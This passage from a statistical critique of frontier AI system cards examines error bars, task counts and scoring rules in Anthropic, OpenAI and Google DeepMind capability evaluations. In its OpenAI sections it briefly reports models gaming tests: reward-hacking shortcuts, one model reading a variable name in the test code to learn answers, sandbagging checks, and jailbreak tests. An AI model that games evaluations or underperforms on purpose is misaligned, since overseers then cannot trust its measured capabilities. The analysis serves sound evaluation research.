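The comparison between models is closer. If Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 had answered separate sets of 322 questions, the margin on the difference between them would be 7.7 points, and a 3-point lead would mean little. But they answered the same questions, so questions that both got right or both got wrong don't affect the difference. If the models disagree on d questions out of n, and their scores differ by $\Delta$, the standard error of the difference is

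$$SE_{\text{diff}}=\frac{\sqrt{d-n\Delta^2}}{n}\times\sqrt{1}\approx\frac{\sqrt d}{n}.$$

A 3-point lead is about ten questions. If the models' answers were unrelated, they would disagree on about 158 questions, which gives the 7.7-point margin. With 60 disagreements, 35 in favour of Mythos 5.1 and 25 in favour of Opus 5, the margin falls to 4.7 points. The lead would be statistically significant only if the models disagreed on about 20 questions or fewer. That seems unlikely, because two passes by the same model could easily disagree on more. Even at an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.77, the highest that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA, two passes would disagree on about 36 questions. Anthropic could show whether the lead is significant by publishing d, the number of disagreements.

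The test settings seem to matter at least as much as these gaps. Anthropic recently updated its version of the VCT to support different thinking and effort settings. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, so the update reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the changes meaningful for CB-1, which is reasonable given how far both models are above the expert average. But the reversal means that a lead of one to three points shouldn't count as evidence that one model knows more virology than another.

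Anthropic doesn't specify what it redrew in the bootstrap behind the VCT error bars, and the choice could more than double the margin. If there were five passes and ρ was 0.5, redrawing questions, with all five answers to each kept together, would give a margin of about 4.2 points. Redrawing individual answers from the pool of 1,610 would give 2.4 points, and redrawing whole passes would give less than 2.

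Only the 4.2-point margin includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. The caption's phrase "across all trials" suggests that the chart shows one of the narrower margins, but the phrase may describe the mean rather than the resampling. Measuring the bars wouldn't show which margin was used, because their width also depends on the number of passes.

### One task, eight attempts, 57 people

For CB-2, Anthropic uses an RNA design test from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that applies AI to gene therapy. The model uses a set of measured sequences to predict the scores of others and design new ones. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the US labour market in machine learning for biology.

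Anthropic set two benchmarks, one at the 75th percentile of the human scores and one at the top human score. Mythos 5.1's average passed the first benchmark for both prediction and design, and its prediction score also passed the 90th percentile. Anthropic concludes that the model matches the top performers in that labour market on "medium-horizon black-box biological sequence design and prediction".

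The conclusion is about a kind of work but rests on a single task. Eight attempts are enough to estimate the model's average on this dataset, compare it with another model's average there, and show that the model can sometimes do very well. They can't be used to estimate how its average would change on a different dataset. The 57 people don't help with that, since they all worked on the same task. The model and the people faced the same problem, so its overall difficulty cancels out of the comparison, but the model may happen to be unusually good at this problem relative to people. With a single task, ρ can't be estimated and the effective sample size for the wider claim is 1.

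The human benchmark is also uncertain. If the 57 people are a random sample of their field, their 75th percentile could lie between about the 64th and 86th percentiles of the field. One Mythos 5.1 attempt beat the best human prediction score, but this is limited evidence that the model outperforms people, because the model would have the best of all 65 scores 12% of the time even if its scores and the human scores came from the same distribution.

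Anthropic also reports slightly less variation between runs than for earlier models. With eight runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from two thirds to twice the measured value, so a slight reduction can't be distinguished from chance.

Each attempt had a budget of two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text a model processes). MCNAIR's review estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the resources, measured by cost, and suggests that the model might do better with more. Averaging eight attempts reduces the effect of luck, but if the budget was too small, all eight scores are too low, and more attempts with the same budget wouldn't correct that.

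Anthropic plots each run as a point, so readers can recover much of the raw data. It leaves out any run that scored below the human median, but draws a line at the mean of each group. If only one of the eight points in a group is missing, a reader can calculate its score by multiplying the mean by eight and subtracting the other seven scores.

### Expert ratings

The most complete raw data in the biology section comes from the least automated test, in which experts in biology and chemistry worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios. They then rated how much it helped, from 0 to 4, and how feasible the result was, from 0 to 3. Anthropic plots one dot per reviewer. Because each scale has only a few steps, a reader can count the dots at each score and calculate any average or interval.

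Summary scores can hide disagreement among experts. Two of the three chemistry experts rated the model 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0, meaning almost no help. Neither the median of 3 nor the mean of 2 shows this split. The biology experts' median was 2.

No expert gave a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. In the April card, Anthropic wrote that it would treat 4s from at least a third of the experts, and from at least three of them, as a meaningful sign of plausible CB-2 capability. If a third of all suitable experts would give a 4, the chance that nobody on a panel would do so is about 4% for a panel of eight and 13% for a panel of five. The April panel had more than a dozen experts. MCNAIR's review suggests that the September exercise may have had fewer than ten, which is close to the smallest panel that could rule out a rate of one third.

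Another exercise had too few teams to detect a difference between specialists and generalists. Five teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists and three didn't. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and Anthropic agrees with the organisers that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise. However, even the strongest possible result, with the specialist teams first and second, would happen by chance one time in ten, so the exercise could suggest that the gap was small but couldn't establish it.

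A small group is enough when the result is far from the threshold. In an April trial, 12 biologists used Mythos Preview to write a laboratory protocol, and graders counted critical failures. Anthropic's threshold was an average below 1.8 critical failures. The average was 4.3, and even the best protocol had two.

### AI research and the capabilities index

Anthropic also tests whether its models could automate AI research. One earlier test used 45 difficult problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The threshold was solving more than half of them, averaged over ten trials. Opus 4.6 came close, solving 21.24 on average, or 47.2%.

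Anthropic defined this threshold for "these 45 problems", which makes it a fixed-suite claim. If ρ was 0.8, the standard error for that claim is about one point, and the model was below the threshold. For similar problems in general, the standard error would be nearly seven points, and the 2.8-point shortfall could easily be chance. Ten complete trials would give an average that is a multiple of 0.1, so the average of 21.24 suggests that Anthropic used a different number of trials or left some out.

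Later models passed the thresholds on most tests of this kind, and Anthropic no longer gives those tests much weight. For Mythos 5.1 it reports results on CoBench, in which the model diagnoses real problems that Anthropic's engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and treats Mythos 5.1's score below that level as evidence that it couldn't replace them. The card doesn't include the number of problems. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, but Anthropic suspects the difference may be an artefact of the test, because staff find Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this work.

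The broadest measure is the Anthropic capabilities index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. It adapts an index from the research organisation Epoch AI and uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties on the same scale. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. For the interval, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range of the middle 95% of results.

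For a simple average, this procedure makes the interval too narrow. Suppose there are N benchmark scores with variance $s^2$. If the benchmarks are a random sample from a much larger set, their average has variance $s^2/N$. Now take a random fraction f of them without replacement. The average of this subset varies around the full average with variance

$$\frac{s^2}{fN}(1-f).$$

The factor $1-f$ appears because the subsets overlap. At f = 1, every subset is the whole set, so the estimates don't vary. Dividing the variance across subsets by the correct variance, $s^2/N$, gives $(1-f)/f$. With f = 0.8, this ratio is 0.25, so the standard error is half what it should be. An analyst can correct for this by doubling each refit's distance from the full estimate, or by using 50% subsamples, for which the ratio is 1. Anthropic's caption doesn't mention any rescaling.

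If the same factor applied to the index, the interval would be about 22 points wide instead of 11. The factor should hold approximately when an estimate depends smoothly on many benchmarks and none of them dominates. That is doubtful for the newest models. Anthropic noted in April that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so a few hard ones determine a frontier model's score. The Mythos 5.1 interval extends 7.0 points above the estimate and 3.8 below, so the refits don't behave like a simple average.

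The interval could still be too narrow after doubling. Scores on related benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, and removing a fifth of the benchmarks at random usually leaves similar ones in. With only 100 refits, each end of the interval also depends on the two or three most extreme results. Doubling is therefore a rough correction, but the published interval is more likely to be too narrow than too wide.

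The interval for a single model's score is also the wrong one to use when comparing models. Mythos 5.1 scores 1.25 points above Opus 5 and 2.52 above Mythos 5, and the three intervals overlap almost completely. As with the VCT, a paired comparison would give a narrower interval. Anthropic could subtract one model's score from another's within each refit, then rescale the differences and publish their spread. The pairing would be imperfect because the models seem to have taken different numbers of benchmarks (n is given as 46, 64 and 97).

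Anthropic uses the index mainly to look for acceleration. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 above the older trend line by about as much as other recent models, and sees no further change in the rate of progress. Such judgements can be imprecise. Anthropic's April estimates of the recent rate of progress ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on which model it chose as the turning point. It named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of uncertainty, which subsampling its existing benchmarks can't fully capture.

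### Why Anthropic relies on several kinds of evidence

In the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cards, Anthropic describes test thresholds as reference points. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision after considering "the totality of the evidence".

In September, Anthropic gave more specific reasons. Automated biology tests are limited in time and designed to bring out particular skills, so they may miss both the risks from general improvements that make research more productive and the difficulty of using a model in a real laboratory. Anthropic therefore calls the tests "necessary but not sufficient" and adds findings from expert and non-expert red-teaming. For AI research, it gives most weight to its own staff's experience using the model. METR, an outside evaluator, reached a compatible conclusion in the same card.

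These are good reasons not to rely on a score of 0.81. Several weak pieces of evidence can also add up to a strong case if their errors are independent, but some of the evidence here shares a weakness. The red-teamers used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its trained refusals, and Anthropic suspects that this version had worse judgement than the released model. Poor judgement is one of the main reasons Anthropic gives for placing the model below CB-2. More reviewers of the same version wouldn't correct the error. Anthropic says it sees similar weaknesses in the released model, but that the issue modestly reduces its confidence.

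The automated results also count against placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It passed the first benchmark on the RNA test and the only one on Dyno's other test, AAV capsid packaging prediction. The case for placing it below the threshold therefore depends on people's judgements of its ideas, strategy and calibration. Anthropic had already called the decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Later in September, Anthropic again cited persisting weaknesses when it placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold.

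MCNAIR's review agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the decision depends too much on a few experts and that no outside body checked it. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also accepts Anthropic's decision on the next model, but asks what higher number would have changed it. The April card gave such a threshold for the expert ratings, a 4 from a third of the panel. Anthropic could state a rule like that before each round of testing, along with the number of experts needed to apply it.

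## OpenAI's system cards and its advice to outside evaluators

OpenAI rates each new model under its Preparedness Framework, which defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in self-improvement.

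The number of tasks matters most when OpenAI rates a model below a threshold, because that rating is based on low scores. Low scores on a handful of tasks may only mean that OpenAI picked the wrong tasks.

### The 21 capability tests

OpenAI ran 21 capability tests of its own on Astra. OpenAI reports the number of tasks for nearly all of them, but the number of attempts per task for only three. It doesn't publish a full set of per-task outcomes, and the text doesn't include error bars for any of the 21 scores. If the capability charts have error bars, the captions don't explain how OpenAI calculated them.

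In the table, a dash means that OpenAI gives no figure in the text. Scores in brackets count the model's refusals as successes.

| Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Scoring rule | Astra's score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | – | pass@1 | 55.78% (63.11%) | 31%, High |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | – | pass@1 | 41.36% (45.37%) | 54%, High |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 32 | most common of 32 answers | 63.33% (90.00%) | 80%, High |
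| TroubleshootingBench | 156, on 52 protocols | – | pass@1 | 48.44% (63.46%) | 36.4%, High |
| AAV capsid packaging | 1 dataset | – | rank correlation | 0.528 | 0.600, Critical |
| SHP2 protein function | 3 datasets | – | mean R², better of two model versions | 0.40 | 0.60, Critical |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 1 dataset | – | composite, better of two versions | 0.45 | 0.75, Critical |
| Phage–plasmid evolution | 1 system, 30 days | – | prediction error, better of two versions | 12.58 | 9.40 or lower, Critical |
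| Protein binding (retiring) | 492 sites on 43 proteins | – | – | 0.0% | 30%, Critical |
| DNA design (retiring) | 550, for 11 proteins | – | win rate over a standard program | 11.27% | 90%, Critical |
| ExploitBench | 41 | 5 | best result over five attempts | 100% | – |
| ExploitBench, recent bugs | – | – | code execution | 31.5% | – |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 | – | right flaw found | 85.4% | – |
| ExploitGym | 869 | – | intended flaw exploited | chart only | – |
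| SRE-Bench | 262, from 19 programs | 4 | pass@1 and pass@4 | 99.2% (pass@4) | – |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 | – | secret recovered | 45.5% | – |
| Research debugging | 41 | – | bugs solved | 78.05% | – |
| KernelGen 1P | – | – | correctness and speed | chart only | – |
| NanoGPT | 1 | – | training time saved | chart only | – |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 12 | – | improvement over base model | chart only | – |
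| MLE-Bench Revised | 72 | – | percentile rank | chart only | – |

Readers can recover some of the missing attempt counts from the decimals. A single pass over 322 virology questions could score 55.59% (179 correct) or 55.90% (180 correct), but not 55.78%. Five attempts per question would produce 1,610 answers, and the score would be 55.78% if 898 were correct and 63.11%, the figure in brackets, if 1,016 were. Five is the smallest number of attempts that fits both scores. By the same reasoning, ProtocolQA had at least three attempts per question.

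This assumes that every question got the same number of attempts and that every answer was either right or wrong. One of those assumptions is probably wrong for TroubleshootingBench, because the smallest number of attempts that fits is seven, which is an unusual number to choose.

TroubleshootingBench is also one of the few tests for which OpenAI describes how tasks are grouped. Scientists wrote up 52 laboratory protocols and wrote three questions about each. Astra's unadjusted score is 12 points above the threshold. If the 156 questions are independent, the standard error is at most 4 points and the score is clearly above the threshold. If Astra gets either all three questions on a protocol right or none, the standard error is nearly 7 points, and the 12-point gap is less than two standard errors.

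The threshold is uncertain too. OpenAI set it at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, which is roughly the third-highest. That score could lie anywhere from about the 52nd to the 94th percentile of all such experts.

### What refusals do to a biology score

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse some biology questions, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of capability. Counting refusals as successes gives an upper limit on the score Astra would get if it answered every question. On the tacit knowledge test, this adjustment adds 27 points, which is more than the 95% margin of sampling error of about 12 points.

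The adjustment also decides the result on that test. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and the adjusted score of 90% means it refused or deflected another 16. Of the 44 it properly answered, it got 86% right, with a 95% interval from about 73% to 94%. The 80% threshold is inside that interval, so the test can't show whether Astra's knowledge is above or below it.

SecureBio, which also tested Astra on the virology questions, excludes refusals and reports 57.8%. Applying that rule to OpenAI's figures gives about 60%. A single set of answers can therefore score 56%, 60% or 63%, depending on how refusals are treated. All three scores are far above the 31% threshold, so the choice of rule doesn't affect the High rating, but it could easily reverse a comparison between two models.

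### Pass@12, pass@1 and the consensus of 32

The table's mixture of scoring rules goes back to earlier cards, in which OpenAI scored hacking challenges by pass@12, self-improvement tests by pass@1, and multiple-choice questions by the most common of 32 answers, which it calls cons@32. Pass@12 suits hacking because an attacker can try an exploit twelve times. Pass@1 suits self-improvement tests because an engineer who asks a model for code wants it to work the first time. Taking a consensus removes some of the randomness from multiple-choice answers.

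But the same ability gets a different score under each rule. If a model gets a task right on 40% of attempts, its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@12 is $1-0.6^{12}$, or 99.8%.

For a question with four options, cons@32 depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If a model answers correctly on 40% of attempts, the right answer wins the vote about 85% of the time when the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options, but only about 13% of the time when they all fall on the same one. Readers therefore can't recover the 40% from the consensus score alone. They can't recover it from pass@12 either, because that score is near 100% whether the model succeeds on 40% of attempts or 95%.

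By September 2026 OpenAI had dropped its old hacking challenges, which had become too easy, along with the pass@12 metric it used for them. The tacit knowledge test still uses cons@32. OpenAI names the metrics for the four High biology tests only in an appendix, added to the card on September 22, about two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2% on the tacit knowledge test, or 47.5 questions out of 60, which is half a question below the 80% threshold. The score includes a half question presumably because OpenAI split a tied vote or averaged two rounds of voting.

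ExploitBench now has the most generous scoring rule. OpenAI gives full credit for a bug if any of five attempts achieves full code execution, and partial credit for the intermediate steps reached across all five. Astra scored 100%, so it exploited each of the 41 bugs at least once. Its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 20% (41 successes in 205 attempts) to 100%. A rate below about 40% would be unlikely to produce a perfect score if all the bugs were equally hard, but they probably aren't.

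Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 222 of 410 runs (54%) on the same 41 bugs, but doesn't report how many of the bugs it exploited. OpenAI's 100% is the share of bugs exploited, and OpenAI doesn't report the success rate across runs. Because the two percentages measure different things, they could come from equally capable models.

The score also includes at least one success with the wrong bug. Astra failed to exploit a bug from 2023, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that to take control. OpenAI warns that exposure to old bugs may have inflated the results, and it built a second version of the test from bugs disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 31.5% on that version and GPT-6 Sol scored 5.5%. The second version is the better test of whether Astra can exploit a new bug, but OpenAI doesn't say how many bugs it contains. The scores could represent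 23 and 4 successes out of 73, 63 and 11 out of 200, or many other pairs.

SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering compiled programs, is better documented because OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4. Within four attempts, Astra solved 260 of the 262 challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 180 (68.7%). All 262 challenges come from 19 original programs in different languages and with different protections. The standard error of GPT-5.6 Sol's score is about 3 percentage points if the challenges are independent, and about 11 if success depends only on which original program a challenge comes from.

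### Ratings below a threshold

OpenAI kept Astra below Critical in biology because the model fell short on four tests covering six datasets. Each dataset contains many measurements. The AAV test, for example, asks the model to predict how well 1,100 variants of a viral shell will package. With that many variants, the standard error of the correlation is only about 0.02, so Astra's 0.528 is convincingly below 0.600 on this dataset. But all the variants belong to one problem, while OpenAI wants to know about biological design in general.

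OpenAI also gives a rough sense of the noise, though it doesn't present it that way. On three of the tests, it ran both the released Astra and a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals, and put the better result in its summary. The two versions scored 0.40 and 0.35 on the protein function test, 0.42 and 0.45 on coronavirus cell entry, and 13.13 and 12.58 on phage evolution. On each test, the gap between versions is much smaller than the gap to the threshold. More attempts would probably not have changed any of the four results, though using a different set of four tests might have. OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary and bases three of them partly on a survey of 14 experts.

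Astra's score of 0.0% on one of the tests OpenAI is retiring shows how a low score can mislead. The model sees five candidate proteins, exactly one of which binds to the target, but isn't told how many do. Naming one at random would be right 20% of the time. Even if the 43 target proteins counted as only 43 independent tasks, a random guesser would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of missing them all. The zero therefore probably reflects the form of Astra's answers, such as naming several candidates, rather than what it knows about proteins. OpenAI is dropping the test for a different reason: some earlier versions of the model worked out the number of true binders from a variable name in the test software.

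The main evidence on self-improvement is Astra's score of 78.05% on debugging OpenAI's own research experiments (32 of 41 bugs, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 88%). OpenAI places the score below its threshold for High but doesn't give the threshold in the text, so readers can't tell whether the interval includes it. Astra was probably not far below High, since its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, received that rating in November, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A few more or fewer solved tasks could therefore have mattered most in self-improvement, where one test has a single task, another has 12 and a third has no stated number.

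OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, published on November 17, includes an exploratory biology test called Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, according to the description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Results from the same academic may concern the same organism or method, so the 21 could be equivalent to as few as seven independent tasks.

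### The Critical rating in cybersecurity

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold by developing exploits for previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The most direct evidence comes from long unsupervised runs against real software. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that the build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

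These successes need no error bar, but they don't show whether the requirement of "many" is met. OpenAI describes "several" such evaluations but doesn't give the number of targets or failures. Irregular, a security lab that tested Astra separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. Seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 35%. Since OpenAI chose the stricter rating, which brings stronger safeguards, an error here would be on the cautious side.

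A small suite can be enough to compare two models when the gap between them is large. On Sandbox Bench, which uses software similar to OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. Even if Sol's one success was on a target that Astra failed, the chance of a result this lopsided between equally capable models would be about 1%. OpenAI splits Astra's successes by type (four of five runtimes, five of 14 file parsers and one of three network proxies). This is the closest it comes to reporting per-task outcomes.

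Irregular's results show both breadth and reliability. On ten long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, so its average on those nine was about 66%. Readers could calculate a standard error if they had the number of attempts and the success rate for each scenario.

### Error bars on refusals, none on capabilities

OpenAI does give 95% intervals elsewhere in the card, for every score in a table of jailbreak tests. These tests measure how often the model refuses prompts designed to get round its training. GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, for example, with an interval from 81.8% to 88.9%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the results are consistent with 400. Every score for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna is a rounded multiple of 0.25 points, and the intervals are close to those for 400 independent prompts.

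Other AI models wrote those prompts, and half of each set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of training. Prompts by the same attacker may exploit the same weakness, so the intervals are reasonable for these 400 prompts and others like them, but probably too narrow for prompts from a new attacker.

Two charts on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) also have 95% intervals. One covers 50 coding tasks with three samples each. OpenAI used the Wilson formula, which works well for rates near 0 or 100% but assumes independent observations. If OpenAI treated all 150 samples as independent, but results from the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size was 75 and the intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide. The only other intervals are in a chart from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra.

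OpenAI mentions statistical significance only for tests of behaviour. It calls Astra's worse score on hateful images "not statistically significant", and uses similar wording for small declines by GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on extremism, sexual content and self-harm. It applies no significance test to the capability scores, although it describes Astra's debugging score as a meaningful improvement.

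Some alignment results come with raw counts, which can be as useful as an interval. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, and readers can calculate from these counts that the difference is more than three standard errors. In September 2026, OpenAI already had the habits and software for this kind of reporting, but it mostly used them to show how safely the model behaves rather than its capabilities.

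### The May 2026 playbook

About three months before the Astra card, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) set out what outside evaluators should report. It starts with the claim an evaluation is meant to support, which may be about what a model can do, how well safeguards resist an attack, or how models compare under equal conditions. Each kind of claim needs a different harness, which is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying. A harness that preserves important context during a long run can let a model finish a task it would otherwise fail.

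OpenAI then asks evaluators to report the content of the tasks, the exact system tested and the budget, which covers turns, tokens, attempts and retries, time and cost. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, it says evaluators should present the result as a lower limit.

OpenAI also advises outside evaluators to check for problems that could invalidate a score: refusals, broken tasks, sandbagging, answers the model has already seen, and reward hacking, in which a model earns credit through a shortcut. It cites METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, which fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when reviewers excluded such shortcuts. It also cites a sandbagging test by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator. GPT-5.5 answered correctly even when high scores might have blocked its release, but it showed signs of knowing about the test in 52% of those samples, so its correct answers are weaker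 evidence that it doesn't sandbag.

The most original suggestion is to report the expected cost per success. If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, that cost is c/p. At $50 an attempt, an exploit that works 2% of the time costs an average of $2,500 per success, which many criminals could afford, though the 2% success rate alone would make the capability look negligible.

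The precision of this measure depends heavily on sample size. If the 2% comes from two successes in 100 independent attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.24% to 7%, and the cost from about $700 to $20,000. An average over tasks can also hide differences between tasks as much as a pooled success rate does. Suppose a model solves six of twenty tasks every time and never solves the rest. The average is 3.3 attempts per success, but an attacker with one particular target would either succeed on the first attempt or never succeed.

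The playbook doesn't ask evaluators to report the number of tasks, the outcome of each task, the grouping of related tasks or any measure of uncertainty. It mentions attempts only as part of the budget, not as part of the sample. It comes closest to distinguishing a fixed suite from a wider population of tasks when it asks evaluators to explain how closely the test reflects the broader claim.

These priorities have some justification. Excluding invalid successes halved METR's estimate, and refusals moved one of Astra's biology scores by 27 points, more than the sampling error on most of these tests. A narrow interval around an invalid score would only make the score look more trustworthy. But many of the validity checks need the same counts. If an evaluator throws out ten successes as reward hacking, readers need to know how many successes and tasks there were to judge the effect.

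OpenAI's card follows some of this advice well. It explains what each test is meant to measure, discloses contamination on ExploitBench, reports refusals both ways, and describes how OpenAI repaired a faulty grader for SEC-Bench Pro. The playbook also calls for reporting the number of attempts, but the card does so for only three of 21 tests. The card gives task counts for almost every test, although the playbook doesn't call for them.

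OpenAI plots some scores against tokens or estimated prices. The only comparison of cost per successful solve in the text comes from Irregular, which reports that a solve costs about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. No dollar figure is given, so a reader can't tell whether an attacker could afford one.

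## Google DeepMind's counts of challenges solved

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives its main cybersecurity result as a count. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, compared with 6 of 12 for the Gemini 2.5 models. The results for stealth and situational awareness are also counts. Readers can see how many tasks there were, but what else they can learn depends on what "solved" means.

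Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. It also sets alert thresholds, meant to flag that a model might reach a CCL before the next risk assessment. A model reaches the cyber CCL if it helps attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro met the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL.

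The Gemini 3 Pro results are worth working through because Google DeepMind explained exactly how it counted the cyber challenges, though Google has since released stronger models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and assesses that model against CCLs and "tracked" levels. Tracked levels trigger assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a CCL, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a newer model on October 28 in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, but the index of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* had no entry for it on November 23.

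### One success in 75 attempts

The 12 hard challenges come from a benchmark of 50 that Google DeepMind developed with an outside partner to test skills used in real cyberattacks. The model must capture a flag, a hidden string that proves its attack worked. Each challenge covers a single bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Google DeepMind also tested earlier models on other suites, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists as easy (InterCode-CTF), medium (an in-house suite) and hard (Hack The Box). It has retired these suites because they added little to the newer benchmark.

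A challenge counts as solved if at least one of N attempts captures the flag. This is pass@N computed from exactly N attempts, so each challenge yields a single yes or no. N varied widely between models, which matters most for challenges on which a model rarely succeeds. The last column of the table shows the probability that a model would get credit for a challenge if it succeeds on 1% of attempts.

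| Model | Attempts per hard challenge | Chance of credit at a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | 10 to 30 | 10% to 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 50 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 87% |

Google DeepMind writes that it increased the number of attempts (N) for newer models to get a better signal on difficult tasks. But Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Flash, so extra attempts can't explain why it solved more challenges than they did. Its longer step limit, custom web search tool and other tools that earlier models lacked might explain part of the gain. Google DeepMind warns against a strict comparison because of these differences.

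### An exact interval for 11 of 12

Each challenge counts once, so the sample size is 12 regardless of the intraclass correlation. A reader can calculate an interval from the count alone, which isn't possible with Anthropic's ExploitBench total. That interval includes the uncertainty from the choice of challenges.

The usual recipe of 1.96 standard errors each way gives a range from 76% to 107%, which is impossible. An exact interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, comes directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the share p at which a model would solve 11 or more challenges out of 12 only 2.5% of the time:

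$$12p^{11}(1-p)+p^{12}=0.025.$$

The solution is about 0.615, which is the lower end of the range. At the upper end, the model would solve 11 or fewer of the 12 challenges only 2.5% of the time, so $1-p^{12}=0.025$ and p is about 0.998. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on such challenges could therefore be anywhere from 62% to nearly 100%, given 75 attempts at each.

| Challenges | Solved | Exact 95% interval |
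|---|---|---|
| Hard, single-step | 11 of 12 | 62% to 99.8% |
| The same, without two shortcut solves | 9 of 12 | 43% to 95% |
| End-to-end attacks | 0 of 13 | 0% to 25% |
| Situational awareness | 3 of 11 | 6% to 61% |
| Stealth | 1 of 4 | 0.6% to 81% |

The second row is there because two of Gemini 3 Pro's eleven solutions used a route the designers hadn't intended. Google DeepMind's experts examined the transcripts and judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them as intended. The company counted both to err on the side of caution. It also disclosed how many solutions used shortcuts, so readers who would exclude them can use 9 of 12.

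The 12 hard challenges came from one development effort and cover four related skills, so these intervals are probably too narrow.

Even the jump from 6 to 11 isn't conclusive evidence that Gemini 3 Pro is better at hacking challenges in general. The evidence would be strongest if it had solved the same six challenges as the older models, plus five more. Even then, two equally capable models that differed on five challenges would split them 5–0, in one direction or the other, about 6% of the time. A suite of 12 challenges can reliably detect only very large differences.

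### What the count leaves out

If Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each hard challenge, it made 900 attempts in total. A challenge counts as solved whether the model succeeded once or every time, so the 11 solves could represent from 11 to 825 successful attempts, or an average success rate per attempt of 1.2% to 92%.

The count would be unstable if most of the solves were rare successes. Suppose the model's true success rate on each of the 11 challenges was 1 in 75. In a second round of 75 attempts, it would have a 63% chance of solving each one again, so it would probably solve about seven, close to the older models' six. If its success rates were all above 10%, it would almost certainly solve the same 11 again. Readers can't tell which case applies, but Google DeepMind could show them by publishing the number of successful attempts on each of the 12 challenges, which it already has.

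Google DeepMind says the test's overall aim is to estimate how much the model would reduce the average cost of a high-impact attack. The missing success rates matter for that estimate because a solve that takes one attempt saves an attacker much more than one that takes 75, especially if failed attempts risk alerting the target. An average success rate would be more useful for the estimate than a count of challenges solved, but it would hide how the successes were spread over the challenges, so the simplest solution is to report both.

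Counting a challenge as solved after a single success is still a cautious rule for hacking, because attackers can often keep trying. But a solve is only evidence of what is possible within a given number of attempts, so "11 of 12 challenges solved" is incomplete without "in 75 attempts".

### Zero out of 13

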